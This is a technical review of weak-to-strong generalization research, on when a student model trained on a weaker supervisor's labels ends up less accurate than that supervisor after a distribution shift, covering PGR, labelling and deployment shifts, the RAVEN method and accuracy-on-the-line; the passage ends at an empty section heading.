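# Predicting when a supervised model will fall below its supervisors after a distribution shift

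## What is compared, and what counts as falling below

Weak-to-strong training teaches a machine-learning model with labels from a less capable source. A label is the answer that goes with an example, such as the animal in a photograph or whether a slice of tissue contains a tumour. The source, a small model or a person, is the *weak supervisor*, and the more capable model trained on the labels is the *strong student*. The student usually ends up more accurate than its supervisor, even though training rewards it for repeating the supervisor's answers. After a change in the data, however, the student can be less accurate than the supervisor, in which case it would have been better to keep using the supervisor.

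Interest in this arrangement comes mostly from AI safety, because people may one day have to supervise models whose work they cannot judge reliably. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) studies a small-scale analogue of that problem, with a weak model as the supervisor instead of a person.

### Training on a weaker model's answers

The procedure starts from pretrained models, which have already learned general patterns from a large body of text or images but have not yet practised the task at hand. It runs as follows:

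1. A small pretrained model trains on correct labels for the task and becomes the supervisor.
2. The supervisor answers a set of examples that it did not train on. A large pretrained model trains on those answers, mistakes included, and becomes the student.
3. A second copy of the large model trains on correct labels. Its accuracy is the *ceiling*: roughly, what the student could have reached with good supervision.

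Step 2 is based on the hope that the large model already represents the task internally, so the weak labels only have to show it which task to do. A student that copied all of its supervisor's answers would be exactly as accurate as the supervisor. To do better, it has to disagree with the supervisor on some of the answers the supervisor gets wrong.

Burns and colleagues tried this with models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The tasks were 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. Students beat their supervisors in virtually every setting. On the language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at about GPT-2's level typically recovered around half of the distance between supervisor and ceiling. On chess, the recovered share was near zero with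 the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modelling, it was roughly 10%. EleutherAI later repeated the exercise with open models, using a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a Llama model of 8 billion. The student recovered some of the distance on all 21 datasets where the ceiling was above the supervisor.

Each of the original experiments drew its training and test examples from a single *distribution*, the source or population that generates the examples. For each language dataset, Burns and colleagues trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. For chess, they drew 50,000 puzzles at random for the supervisor, took another 50,000 for the student and tested on 5,000. So the supervisor labelled the same sort of example it had learned from, and the test used more of the same. The "virtually every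 setting" result is strong within that limit, but it is very little evidence about a student whose data have changed.

### Accuracy, agreement and the lead

*Accuracy* is the share of examples on which a model's answer is correct. *Agreement* is the share on which two models give the same answer, right or wrong. Measuring accuracy requires correct labels, but agreement can be measured by running both models on unlabeled inputs.

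The *lead* is the difference that decides whether a reversal has happened:

**lead = accuracy of the student − accuracy of the supervisor, on the same data**

A negative lead means that the student has fallen below its supervisor.

When the student and supervisor give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the student's lead depends only on the examples where they differ. Suppose they answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and differ on 200. Exactly one of them is right on each of those 200. If the student is right on 120 and the supervisor on 80, the lead is +4 percentage points. If the counts are reversed, it is −4. Agreement is 80% in both cases, which limits the lead to 20 points in either direction but doesn't determine which model is more accurate.

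"Below" also depends on what the student is compared with. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) distinguishes beating one's own supervisor, beating the best of several supervisors, and matching a student trained on correct labels, and shows that none of these implies another. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds a comparison with a strong model trained on the few correct labels available. For an alarm, the student's own supervisor seems the right comparison, because one can go back to it if the student is worse.

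### Why performance gap recovered makes a poor alarm

Papers in this field mostly report a different number, *performance gap recovered* or PGR, which Burns and colleagues introduced:

**PGR = lead ÷ (accuracy of the ceiling − accuracy of the supervisor)**

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1, or 100%, means it is as good as it would have been if trained on correct labels. PGR is still the standard measure. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a team of AI agents try to raise PGR on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97, while two human researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning older methods. A method that scored well on one dataset did not always work on others. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that one of the agents' methods worked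 on mathematics but made results worse on code.

PGR was positive in an image experiment by Burns and colleagues. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the student was built on DINO ViT-B/8, a much stronger vision model. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the supervisor scored 56.6%, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%. The student led the supervisor by 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, which gives a PGR of 41.5%.

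*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reports a negative example with the same pair of models, tested on satellite images from a different period than the supervisor's training data. The supervisor scored 26.18%, the student 25.68% and the ceiling 59.72%. The student's lead is therefore −0.50 points out of a possible gain of 33.54, which gives a PGR of about −1.5%.

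So far the two measures agree in sign, but they can rank cases quite differently because PGR depends on the size of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. The upper two rows below come from the image experiment of Burns and colleagues. The lower two come from Jeon and colleagues, whose students learned from a combination of three supervisors' labels with no shift in the data.

| Task and student | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Lead | Reported PGR |
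|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | +7.6 | 41.5% |
| ImageNet, DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | +4.1 | 57.8% |
| ImageNet, DINO ViT-B/8 | 54.90 | 49.98 | 74.49 | −4.92 | −23.99% |
| Amazon reviews, Llama 8B | 69.74 | 66.29 | 71.33 | −3.45 | −217.89% |

(Jeon and colleagues average PGR over repeated runs, so their values differ slightly from the ratio of the averaged accuracies.) The student that lost 3.45 points has a PGR nine times as far below zero as the student that lost 4.92, because PGR divides the loss by the gap between supervisor and ceiling, which was only 1.59 points on the review task.

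Division also magnifies measurement error. A one-point error in the lead moves PGR by about 5 percentage points when the possible gain is 19.59, and by about 63 when it is 1.59. On a test set of 1,000 examples, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, nearly as large as the 1.59-point gain. If the ceiling model scores below the supervisor, the denominator is negative and PGR takes the opposite sign from the lead. With invented scores of 70 for the supervisor, 66 for the student and 68 for the ceiling, PGR is −4 ÷ −2, or 200%, even though the student scores four points below its supervisor.

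Researchers get around this by choosing their cases. Wen and colleagues picked two models with a substantial gap between them. EleutherAI excluded four datasets on which all three models were nearly perfect, and one of its graphs cuts off some extremely low PGRs. These choices are reasonable in an experiment, but someone running an alarm has to use the models they have. They also can't calculate PGR, because the ceiling's accuracy on the new data is unknown without correct labels.

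*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a theoretical study of linear regression, uses a strict inequality to determine whether the student beats its teacher, and PGR to measure how well. An alarm needs both the sign of the lead, which the inequality gives, and its size. Size matters partly because a student ten points below its supervisor is a more urgent problem than one that is half a point below, and partly because tiny leads are hard to establish even with labels. If exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of examples, the standard error of the lead from *n* labelled examples is about √(0.2/*n*). It would then take about 32,000 labelled examples to put a half-point deficit, like the one on satellite images, two standard errors from zero.

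### Two places where the data can change

Weak-to-strong training involves data at three points: when the supervisor learns, when the student learns, and when someone uses the student. Burns and colleagues kept the data alike at all three, as Jeon and colleagues point out. Shifts are usually described relative to a model's training data. In the experiments in *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), *in-distribution* (ID) data come from the same source as the training data, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) data come from a different one.

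In a **labelling shift**, the supervisor labels data unlike those it learned from. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a radiologist used to one type of imaging who misreads scans from a different machine. A student trained on those readings gets worse labels than the radiologist's record on familiar scans would suggest. Some of the labels may be confidently wrong, and *Trust Functions* (2026) warns that such labels can destabilise the student's training.

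In a **deployment shift**, the training labels are as good as usual, and the distribution changes after training. For example, a student might learn to spot tumours in tissue slides from a few hospitals, trained by a supervisor familiar with those hospitals, and then be used in a different one. Camelyon17, a dataset that Miller and colleagues examined, has this kind of shift, since its OOD test slides come from a hospital absent from the training data, where staining and imaging differ. The new slides are unfamiliar to both supervisor and student, and the question is whose performance drops more.

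The shifts can occur together. They leave an engineer with somewhat different materials:

| | Labelling shift | Deployment shift |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's training data | Old source, correct labels | Old source, correct labels |
| Student's training data | New source, supervisor's labels | Old source, supervisor's labels |
| Data for checking accuracy | Old source, correct labels | Old source, correct labels |
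| Data in use | New source, no correct labels | New source, no correct labels |
| Student–supervisor agreement | Measurable on both sources | Measurable on both sources |
| Ceiling model | Impossible to train | Possible to train with enough old labels, impossible to score on new data |

Measuring agreement on new data requires the supervisor's answers there, which cost almost nothing from a model but a good deal from a radiologist. After a labelling shift, those answers already exist as the student's training labels, but agreement on training examples tends to be high because the student has fitted them, so it is better to hold some inputs out of training. After such a shift, the old data are in-distribution only for the supervisor. One can still score the student on them, but applying a regularity observed among models that all trained on the old source requires the further assumption that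 it also holds for the student.

### The probit transform

Comparisons between old and new data usually put accuracy and agreement on a stretched scale, using the *probit transform*. It converts a share *p* to Φ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point with a fraction *p* of the area under the bell curve to its left.

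| Accuracy or agreement | 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probit | −0.52 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 1.28 | 1.64 | 2.33 |

The probit transform stretches accuracy most near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 55% covers 0.13 probit units, while going from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, covers 0.36. Miller and colleagues use the transform because a quantity bounded between 0 and 1 can follow a straight line only over a limited range. They found that the trends across models were substantially more precise after the transform.

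The probit always rises with accuracy, so using it never changes which of two models is ahead. The satellite-image supervisor's accuracy of 26.18% becomes −0.638, and its student's 25.68% becomes −0.653, which is still lower. The size of a gap does need converting back to accuracy, because a difference of 0.1 probit units is about 4 percentage points near 50% accuracy and only about 1 point near 95%.

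### The prediction task

The task is to decide whether a student's accuracy on new data is lower than its supervisor's, and to estimate by how much. The inputs are the two models, a sample of old data with correct labels, and a sample of new data without labels. Further models may be available to run on both samples. A method can fail by missing a reversal or by falsely detecting one. Burns and colleagues listed a broader version of this task, estimating a model's error at test time without labels, among their open questions.

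Unlabeled data alone cannot determine whether a student will fall below its supervisor after a distribution shift. Li and Cai prove this for a class of linear students, using mean squared error instead of accuracy. In their example, *u*, *z* and *v* are independent coin flips, each worth +1 or −1. The supervisor predicts 2*u* + *z* + *v*. The student can represent *u* and *z* but not *v*, so it learns 2*u* + *z*.

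- If the truth is ½*u* + *v*, the supervisor's error is 1.5² + 1² = 3.25 and the student's is 1.5² + 1² + 1² = 4.25. The student has fallen below.
- If the truth is −½*u* − *v*, the supervisor's error is 2.5² + 1² + 2² = 11.25 and the student's is 2.5² + 1² + 1² = 8.25. The student is comfortably ahead.

The inputs and both models' answers are identical in the two cases, so no amount of unlabeled data can distinguish them. Correct labels on old data help only to the extent that a model's performance there is related to its performance on the new data, and that relationship has to be an observed regularity. The main candidate is the pattern Miller and colleagues documented, in which many models' accuracies on old and new data fall close to a single line. Such a pattern can hold for one shift but not the next.

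## When students have fallen below their supervisors

Students quite often fall below their supervisors when the supervisor has to label data unlike its own training data. Jeon and colleagues took a pair of image models in which the student is comfortably more accurate than its supervisor on ordinary photographs, and repeated the training on 19 kinds of damaged photograph. On 11 of the 19, the student was less accurate than its supervisor on average. Most of these shortfalls were small, though, and the count combines two experiments with rather different results.

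### Damaged photographs

The supervisor was AlexNet, trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the student was DINO ResNet-50. They were compared on ImageNet-C, a collection of ImageNet photographs with artificial damage such as blur, noise and frost. For each type of damage, AlexNet labelled some of the photographs and the student trained on those labels. Both models were then tested on other photographs with the same type of damage.

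On undamaged pictures, AlexNet scored 56.26% and the ceiling was 64.00%. The student recovered about 74% of that gap, which is a lead of nearly 6 points. On damaged pictures PGR never rose above 45%, and the number of negative results depended on the version of AlexNet:

- With AlexNet as downloaded, PGR was negative on 6 of the 19 types. Jeon and colleagues ran this version on five random splits of the pictures.
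- After they replaced AlexNet's final layer and retrained it, PGR was negative on 14 of the 19. Here they retrained the layer five times from different random starting points.

The published figure of 11 comes from averaging the two PGRs for each type of damage. One of the 14 looks like a mistake. On fog, the student scored slightly higher than the supervisor (14.04% versus 13.92%), but the reported PGR is −2.75%. Recalculating the fog PGR from the accuracies lowers the 14 to 13 and the 11 to 10.

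These are some of the results with the retrained AlexNet, in order of the supervisor's accuracy:

| Damage | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 44.34 | 47.66 | 60.06 | +3.32 |
| Brightness | 40.64 | 43.72 | 58.90 | +3.08 |
| JPEG compression | 35.74 | 35.02 | 53.16 | −0.72 |
| Zoom blur | 16.02 | 14.66 | 40.64 | −1.36 |
| Frost | 10.50 | 9.28 | 36.88 | −1.22 |
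| Glass blur | 9.56 | 7.82 | 31.80 | −1.74 |
| Contrast | 8.40 | 8.46 | 52.40 | +0.06 |
| Gaussian noise | 4.68 | 3.90 | 40.10 | −0.78 |

Glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels as frosted glass would, produced the largest loss. The supervisor's accuracy was 9.56% and the student's was 7.82%, so the student gave 18% fewer correct answers. The result was consistent, with a PGR of −7.78% and a standard deviation of only 0.17 over the five runs. In the other cases where the student fell below its supervisor, it did so by 0.20 to 1.36 points.

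AlexNet's labels held the student back, since more than 90% of them were wrong on the worst types of damage. The student's pretraining doesn't seem to have been the problem. With correct labels, the same DINO model could recognize many of the damaged photographs, reaching 31.80% accuracy on glass blur and 52.40% on low-contrast pictures.

The supervisor's accuracy on the new data, even if known, can therefore signal a risk that the student will fall below the supervisor, but can't show whether it has. The student gained more than a fraction of a point only on the two types of damage where the retrained AlexNet scored above 40%. Below 40%, the leads ran from −1.74 to +0.12 in no clear order. The supervisor was about equally inaccurate on glass blur and contrast, but the student fell below it on one and roughly matched it on the other. With AlexNet as downloaded, the two types of damage were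 further apart, at −9.0% PGR for glass blur and +2.7% for contrast.

All of this is labelling shift, since the student was trained and tested on blurred pictures. The results provide no direct evidence about deployment shift.

### Wild animals, tissue slides and satellite images

Artificial damage can be harsher than the changes people meet in practice. Jeon and colleagues also tested labelling shift on three datasets with natural shifts: iWildCam (animals photographed by automatic cameras, with new camera locations), Camelyon17 (tissue slides, with a new hospital) and FMoW (satellite images, with a new period). The supervisor, AlexNet, learned from correctly labelled images from the old source. The student was now the stronger DINO ViT-B/8. Of the images from the new source, 70% were used to train the student, 10% to choose training settings and 20% for the test.

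With ordinary weak-to-strong training, the average student beat its supervisor on iWildCam, 46.82% to 43.83%, and on Camelyon17, 67.83% to 66.90%. On FMoW, the satellite-image dataset discussed earlier, it was half a point behind. Both leads were small compared with the ceilings, which were 94.76% on iWildCam and 97.93% on Camelyon17, and with the same student's 12-point lead on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

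Those supervisors were all copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting points. Jeon and colleagues repeated the experiment with supervisors of three different designs, and then with copies of AlexNet trained on different groups of cameras, hospitals or periods. The student's average lead, in percentage points, changed as follows:

| Supervisors | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|
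| AlexNet, different random starts | +2.99 | +0.93 | −0.50 |
| AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet | +0.97 | +0.59 | +0.73 |
| AlexNet, different parts of the old data | −5.39 | +1.94 | +0.26 |

The largest average shortfall in these experiments was on iWildCam, where the student scored 48.41% and its supervisors 53.80%. But with another set of supervisors, the student's largest lead in the table was also on iWildCam. The outcome depends on the supervisor as well as the shift, so datasets can't be sorted into safe and unsafe ones. An alarm would have to be based on the pair of models in use.

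Averages also hide reversals in individual runs. In the ten iWildCam runs behind the first row, the standard deviation of accuracy was 6.63 points for the supervisors and 1.56 for the students. The standard deviation of a difference can't be smaller than the difference between the standard deviations, so the students' leads, which averaged 2.99 points, had a standard deviation of at least 6.63 − 1.56 = 5.07. If the leads were roughly normally distributed, more than a quarter of the students were below their supervisors. The same calculation for Camelyon17 gives more than a third. These are estimates from summary figures, and ten runs is not many, but reversals were probably much more common than you would guess from one negative average out of three.

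The supervisors' accuracy on familiar data would have been little help in predicting which students would fall below them. On each dataset, all the copies of AlexNet were within about two points of one another on data from the old source, and their accuracies diverged only on the new source. Jeon and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between a supervisor's accuracy on the new data and its student's. But accuracy varied much less among the students than among the supervisors, so the most accurate supervisors were the most likely to outperform their students.

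### Text, where students stayed ahead

In the text experiments, the average student beat its supervisor under every shift. On Amazon reviews by new reviewers, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat its 1-billion-parameter supervisor by 0.43 points. Qwen students with 7 and 14 billion parameters beat a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor by 1.35 and 4.63 points. On medical exam questions, the supervisor learned from an Indian exam, then labelled questions from an American one. Two medical language models trained on its labels beat it by 0.30 and 1.87 points.

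These results do not show that language models are immune. The change of reviewers was mild. The Llama supervisor's score fell only from 69.74% on familiar reviewers to 68.17% on new ones, whereas AlexNet lost most of its accuracy on many kinds of damaged photograph. On the medical questions, the student had very little to gain or lose, because the supervisor scored 25.70%, about what guessing would give with four options, and the smaller student reached only 27.60% even when trained on correct labels.

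Jeon and colleagues also trained chatbots on a weak model's preferences between replies. The weak model had learned which replies were helpful and then had to judge which were harmless. GPT-4o, used as the evaluator, preferred the student's replies to those of the model before training in 61.38% of cases, against 59.82% for the supervisor. In a second experiment, which moved from summaries to human-like conversation, the figures were 67.86% for the student and 57.50% for the supervisor. As in the other text results, the student did better than its supervisor, though these figures are win rates rather than accuracies.

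### RAVEN: learning which supervisor to follow

Since supervisors that look alike on familiar data can differ so much on new data, a student with several of them could gain by listening to the right one. Jeon and colleagues built a method called RAVEN to do this without correct labels. It uses at least three supervisors and trains only a final classifying layer on top of the pretrained student:

1. The student first trains on the examples to which all the supervisors give the same answer. Each supervisor has equal weight during this warm-up, which takes 10%, 20% or 50% of the training.
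2. The student then trains on all the examples. Each label is now a weighted average of the supervisors' predictions, with weights that add up to 1.
3. At every step, the method adjusts the student to fit the combined labels, and the weights to fit the student.

Adjusting the weights works through agreement. For supervisor *i*, let *Cᵢ* be the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the student gives to that supervisor's answer. When the supervisors are confident in their answers, the training loss is close to

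**loss = θ₁C₁ + θ₂C₂ + … + θₘCₘ**

where θᵢ is the weight of supervisor *i*. Reducing this loss means moving weight towards the supervisor with the lowest *Cᵢ*, the one whose answers the student already finds most probable. Without the warm-up, that could simply be the supervisor that happened to resemble the student's untrained final layer. After the warm-up the student has learned from the supervisors' shared answers. If the most accurate supervisor is also the one closest to the group's combined view, it gets the most weight.

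That "if" is an assumption, but it mostly held. By the end of training, the method usually gave the highest weight to the supervisor that was most accurate on the new data, although it had seen no correct labels there. When it picked the wrong one, the supervisors tended to differ more in accuracy, so there was more to lose from a bad choice. On Camelyon17, the standard deviation of their accuracies was 6.91 points when the method picked wrong and 3.38 when it picked right. On iWildCam, it was 9.82 and 7.11. The method made no wrong picks on FMoW.

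RAVEN with three supervisors improved all three natural-image results:

| Dataset | Average supervisor | Ordinary student | Student with equal weights | RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 43.83 | 46.82 | 49.38 | 52.79 |
| Camelyon17 | 66.90 | 67.83 | 72.18 | 73.67 |
| FMoW | 26.18 | 25.68 | 27.54 | 29.46 |

A little over half of the improvement over the ordinary student comes from having three supervisors instead of one. The comparison with the average supervisor also favors RAVEN, since someone with three supervisors might prefer to go back to the best of them. If the supervisors' accuracies were independent and normally distributed, the best of three would on average be 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, or about 49.4% on iWildCam, 71.3% on Camelyon17 and 28.6% on FMoW. RAVEN's accuracy is still higher, though by less than a point on FMoW. RAVEN also did about as well as a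 student trained only on the best supervisor, which nobody could identify in practice without correct labels.

With RAVEN, the student outperformed its supervisor on 17 of the 19 types of damaged photographs. On most of those where the ordinary student had been behind, the new lead was small, between 0.06 and 1.01 points. The student still trailed on frost (9.90% against the supervisor's 10.50%) and glass blur (8.27% against 9.56%). One plausible reason is that supervisors of the same design make many of the same mistakes on such pictures. RAVEN counts a shared mistake as unanimous agreement and so uses it in the warm-up.

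RAVEN therefore lowers the risk of a reversal but does not detect one. A user would still need a way to tell glass blur from the 17 types where RAVEN worked.

### When the two models learn from different mixtures

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) gives a theoretical account of such failures. A spurious correlation is a link between the right answer and a feature that accompanies it in most of the training data but doesn't determine it. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Of 4,795 training pictures, only 56 show a waterbird over land and 184 a landbird over water. Together, these 5% of pictures are the *minority group*, and a model that relies on the background will tend to get them wrong.

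In weak-to-strong training, the minority group's share can differ between the supervisor's labelled data (*s*), the student's unlabelled data (*u*) and the test data (*t*). Liu and colleagues calculated how these shares affect the squared error of a linear supervisor and a linear student. Both models can represent the truth exactly, and the supervisor's mistakes come from having a limited number of noisy ground-truth labels. The supervisor mixes the useful features with features of the group, such as the background, while the student separates them better.

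The formulas are simplest when the two models represent the group in unrelated ways and the student has unlimited *pseudolabels* (labels produced by the supervisor). Leaving out a factor that both errors share, they are:

**supervisor's error = p + D(t − s)²**

**student's error = 1 + D(u − s)²**

Here *p* is the number of dimensions the supervisor uses for the group, plus one, so it is at least 2. *D* is the squared distance between the two groups in the supervisor's representation, relative to the spread within each group.

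The student can fall below its supervisor because its formula contains *u* where the supervisor's contains *t*. The student doesn't share the supervisor's representation of the group, so it can't copy how the supervisor's answers vary with the background, and it learns their average over its own training data. The supervisor is most reliable on a mixture like the one it learned from, with a minority share of *s*, and its error grows with the square of the distance from *s*. If *u* is far from *s*, the student learns the supervisor's behaviour on a mixture the supervisor handles badly. More pseudolabels only make the student copy that behaviour more precisely, so it can fail even with an unlimited number of them.

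In an example that Liu and colleagues give, the minority share is 0.4 in the supervisor's data, 0.1 in the student's and 0.5 in the test. The student falls below when 1 + 0.09*D* is greater than *p* + 0.01*D*, which happens if *D* exceeds 12.5(*p* − 1). The first row below shows this case with *p* = 2 and *D* = 20. The other two rows apply the same formulas to each kind of shift on its own:

| Shift | *s* | *u* | *t* | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
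|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling and deployment | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Deployment only | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Labelling only | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

The student falls behind only when the shifts are combined. Under labelling shift alone, *u* equals *t*, so the mixture adds the same amount to both errors and the student keeps its advantage of *p* − 1. The same holds in the full theory, where the two models' representations can overlap, but the advantage shrinks as they become more alike.

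That seems to conflict with the results of Jeon and colleagues, who tested labelling shift alone and found that their students did fall below their supervisors. The most likely explanation is that AlexNet's mistakes on blurred photographs differ from the supervisor's mistakes in the theory, where enough labelled data would make the supervisor right about both groups. AlexNet had over a million labelled photographs and was still wrong about most blurred ones, so its errors were probably systematic, and a student can learn a systematic error as easily as a correct rule. The students also had a limited number of pseudolabels, which adds further error. The theory gives a clear reason why mismatched data can be harmful, but it doesn't cover every way a student can fall below its supervisor.

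A weakly pretrained student can fail to overtake its supervisor even without a distribution shift. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested hundreds of partly trained versions of two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo, as students. Versions from early in pretraining failed to overtake their supervisors, while later ones succeeded.

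### Testing the mixtures on real images

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of mismatched mixtures on four image datasets. Besides Waterbirds, they used faces in which age correlates with gender, objects with typical backgrounds, and a set they made of cats indoors and dogs outdoors. The minority group made up 5% or less of each dataset's original training data. They formed ten supervisor–student pairs from five pretrained image models and always tested on balanced data.

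When the supervisor was trained on balanced data, raising the minority share in the student's data increased the student's lead in 36 of 40 combinations of dataset and pair. Balanced data usually help, so the test with a supervisor trained on the original, skewed data is more informative. In that test, making the student's data more balanced reduced its lead in 32 of the 40 combinations. As the theory predicts, the student's lead was usually larger when its data were skewed like the supervisor's than when they were balanced like the test data.

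These results are good evidence about the direction of the effect, but they show students' leads over their supervisors shrinking, and many of those leads will have stayed positive. Jeon and colleagues' experiments are still better evidence of how often a student falls below its supervisors.

### Training on the labels most likely to be right

Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy that, unlike RAVEN, needs only one supervisor. After the usual training, they select the examples on which the student is most confident and train it again on the supervisor's labels for those. The second round uses a loss that penalizes the student less for giving a label a low probability. If the student gives a label the probability *p*, the loss is (1 − *pᑫ*)/*q*, where *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. With *q* = 0.7, a label to which the student gives a probability of 1% has a loss of 1.37, compared with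 4.61 under the usual loss of −ln *p*. A few absurd labels therefore have less influence on what the student learns.

When the supervisor was skewed and the student's data was balanced, almost all the confident examples came from the majority group, where the supervisor's labels were nearly always right. Selecting these examples moves the student's mixture back towards the supervisor's, as the theory recommends.

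The extra round raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 cases. The mean improvement ranged from 4.32% on the faces to 11.73% on the objects with typical backgrounds. These are relative improvements, so a gain of 5% takes a student from 80% accuracy to 84%. They are measured against the student's own earlier accuracy, so they don't show how often the method brought a student from below its supervisor to above it. All three exceptions occurred with a skewed supervisor and balanced student data, one of the two mismatches the method was meant to fix.

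A supervisor can be confident and wrong, so its confidence is a risky guide to which of its labels are correct. *Trust Functions* instead trains a small neural network to estimate whether each label is correct from the supervisor's internal activations. The network learns from a related dataset with correct labels, and the student then trains only on the labels the network scores highest. In one experiment, the network learned from one collection of multiple-choice questions and scored labels on five others. A 14-billion-parameter student reached 87.1% after training on the most trusted labels, compared with 86.0% using randomly chosen labels from the supervisor and 87.0% using correct labels.

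These figures come from a student that was in no danger of falling below its supervisor. It scored 79.4% before any training, while its supervisor scored only 52.6%. The 101.3% "recovery" reported for this student measures progress from its untrained accuracy, so it isn't comparable with PGR. The scores became less reliable when the task changed format, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. The approach suits someone who has correct labels for a similar task and needs to clean up the supervisor's answers before training.

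### Changes that come after training

Deployment shift has received much less direct testing in this work. Jeon and colleagues always tested the student on the kind of data it had trained on. Liu and colleagues came closest, in runs where the supervisor and the student both learned from skewed data and were then tested on balanced data. On average, the student stayed ahead of its supervisor on all four datasets. That is mildly reassuring and fits the second row of the table of errors above, but it is an average over ten pairs of models. The shift also changed only the proportions of familiar groups, while moving to a new hospital changes the images themselves.

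In *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied a more drastic shift, using human cells that contained Cas13d, an enzyme that cuts RNA. They wanted to predict how strongly the enzyme affected each RNA transcript, but had no direct measurements. Their weak supervisor was a formula that scored each transcript by its change between day 2 and day 7 in a cell line called HEK293FT. They trained simple models to predict these scores from each transcript's abundance in one set of cells, then applied the models to another set.

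They measured success partly with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. A linear model had an *R*² of 0.356 on the cells it had trained on. When it trained on one cell line, K562, and was tested on another, HEK293FT, its *R*² was still 0.331. When it trained on day 2 and was tested on day 7 of the same cell line, *R*² fell to −0.145, and two models more flexible than the linear one did even worse. This happened because abundance in HEK293FT had a correlation of −0.468 with the weak scores on day 2, but the correlation had vanished by day 7.

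There are several reasons to doubt this apparent contrast between a harmless shift and a ruinous one. Calculating the scores involves subtracting the day-2 measurement, which builds in some negative correlation with day-2 abundance. Besides being older, the day-7 cells went through a different type of RNA sequencing, with about a seventh as many reads as the day-2 cells from the same line. When Shoeibi and colleagues recalculated the scores using separate transcripts, the transfer between cell lines failed as well, with an *R*² of −0.227 for the linear model. All the results are single estimates without error bars.

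Shoeibi and colleagues could only compare the predictions with the weak scores, because the true effects were unknown. Their experiment therefore shows that a model can stop reproducing its supervisor's labels after a shift, but not whether it has become less accurate than the supervisor. Testing that directly requires correct labels for the new data. With Camelyon17, for example, one could train a supervisor on some of the old hospitals' slides, have it label others to train the student, and then score both models on the new hospital's slides. Jeon and colleagues had everything needed for this test, but they trained their student on the new hospital's slides.

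## What accuracy on old data says about the order on new data

If ordinary models are any guide, a student that is more accurate than its supervisor on old data will probably also be more accurate on new data. Miller and colleagues documented rising lines that relate models' accuracy on old data to their accuracy on new data. Two models exactly on such a line have the same order on both, so the order can reverse only if at least one model is off the line. How likely that is depends on how closely models follow the line and on whether the student and supervisor belong on the same one.

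### The evidence for a line

Researchers wanted to know whether years of work on the same test sets had fitted image classifiers to those particular pictures, so they collected new test sets by the original procedures. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) summarizes the results. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet. Yet the new scores were almost a linear function of the old ones.

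Miller and colleagues then tried this on many more shifts, with over 3,000 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers, random forests, nearest neighbours and logistic regression. They trained each model separately on correctly labelled data from the old source, scored it on an old and a new test set, and plotted the two scores on probit axes. In the table, *R*² is the share of the variation in new scores that the line accounts for.

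| Old data and new data | Models | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected version (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10, same classes with pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10, same photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet, newly collected version (ImageNet-V2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW satellite images, later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, new cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
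| iWildCam, new cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, stopping its training early or training it on as little as 1% of the data moved it along the CIFAR-10.2 line but not off it. This is encouraging when supervisors are weak only because they are small or had little training data.

The lines also slope upwards. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), which extends the pattern to agreement between models, reports slopes from 0.373 to 0.952 for lines fitted to eight shifts. A positive slope below 1 means that models are closer together in probit units on the new data but stay in the same order.

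### Shifts that break the pattern

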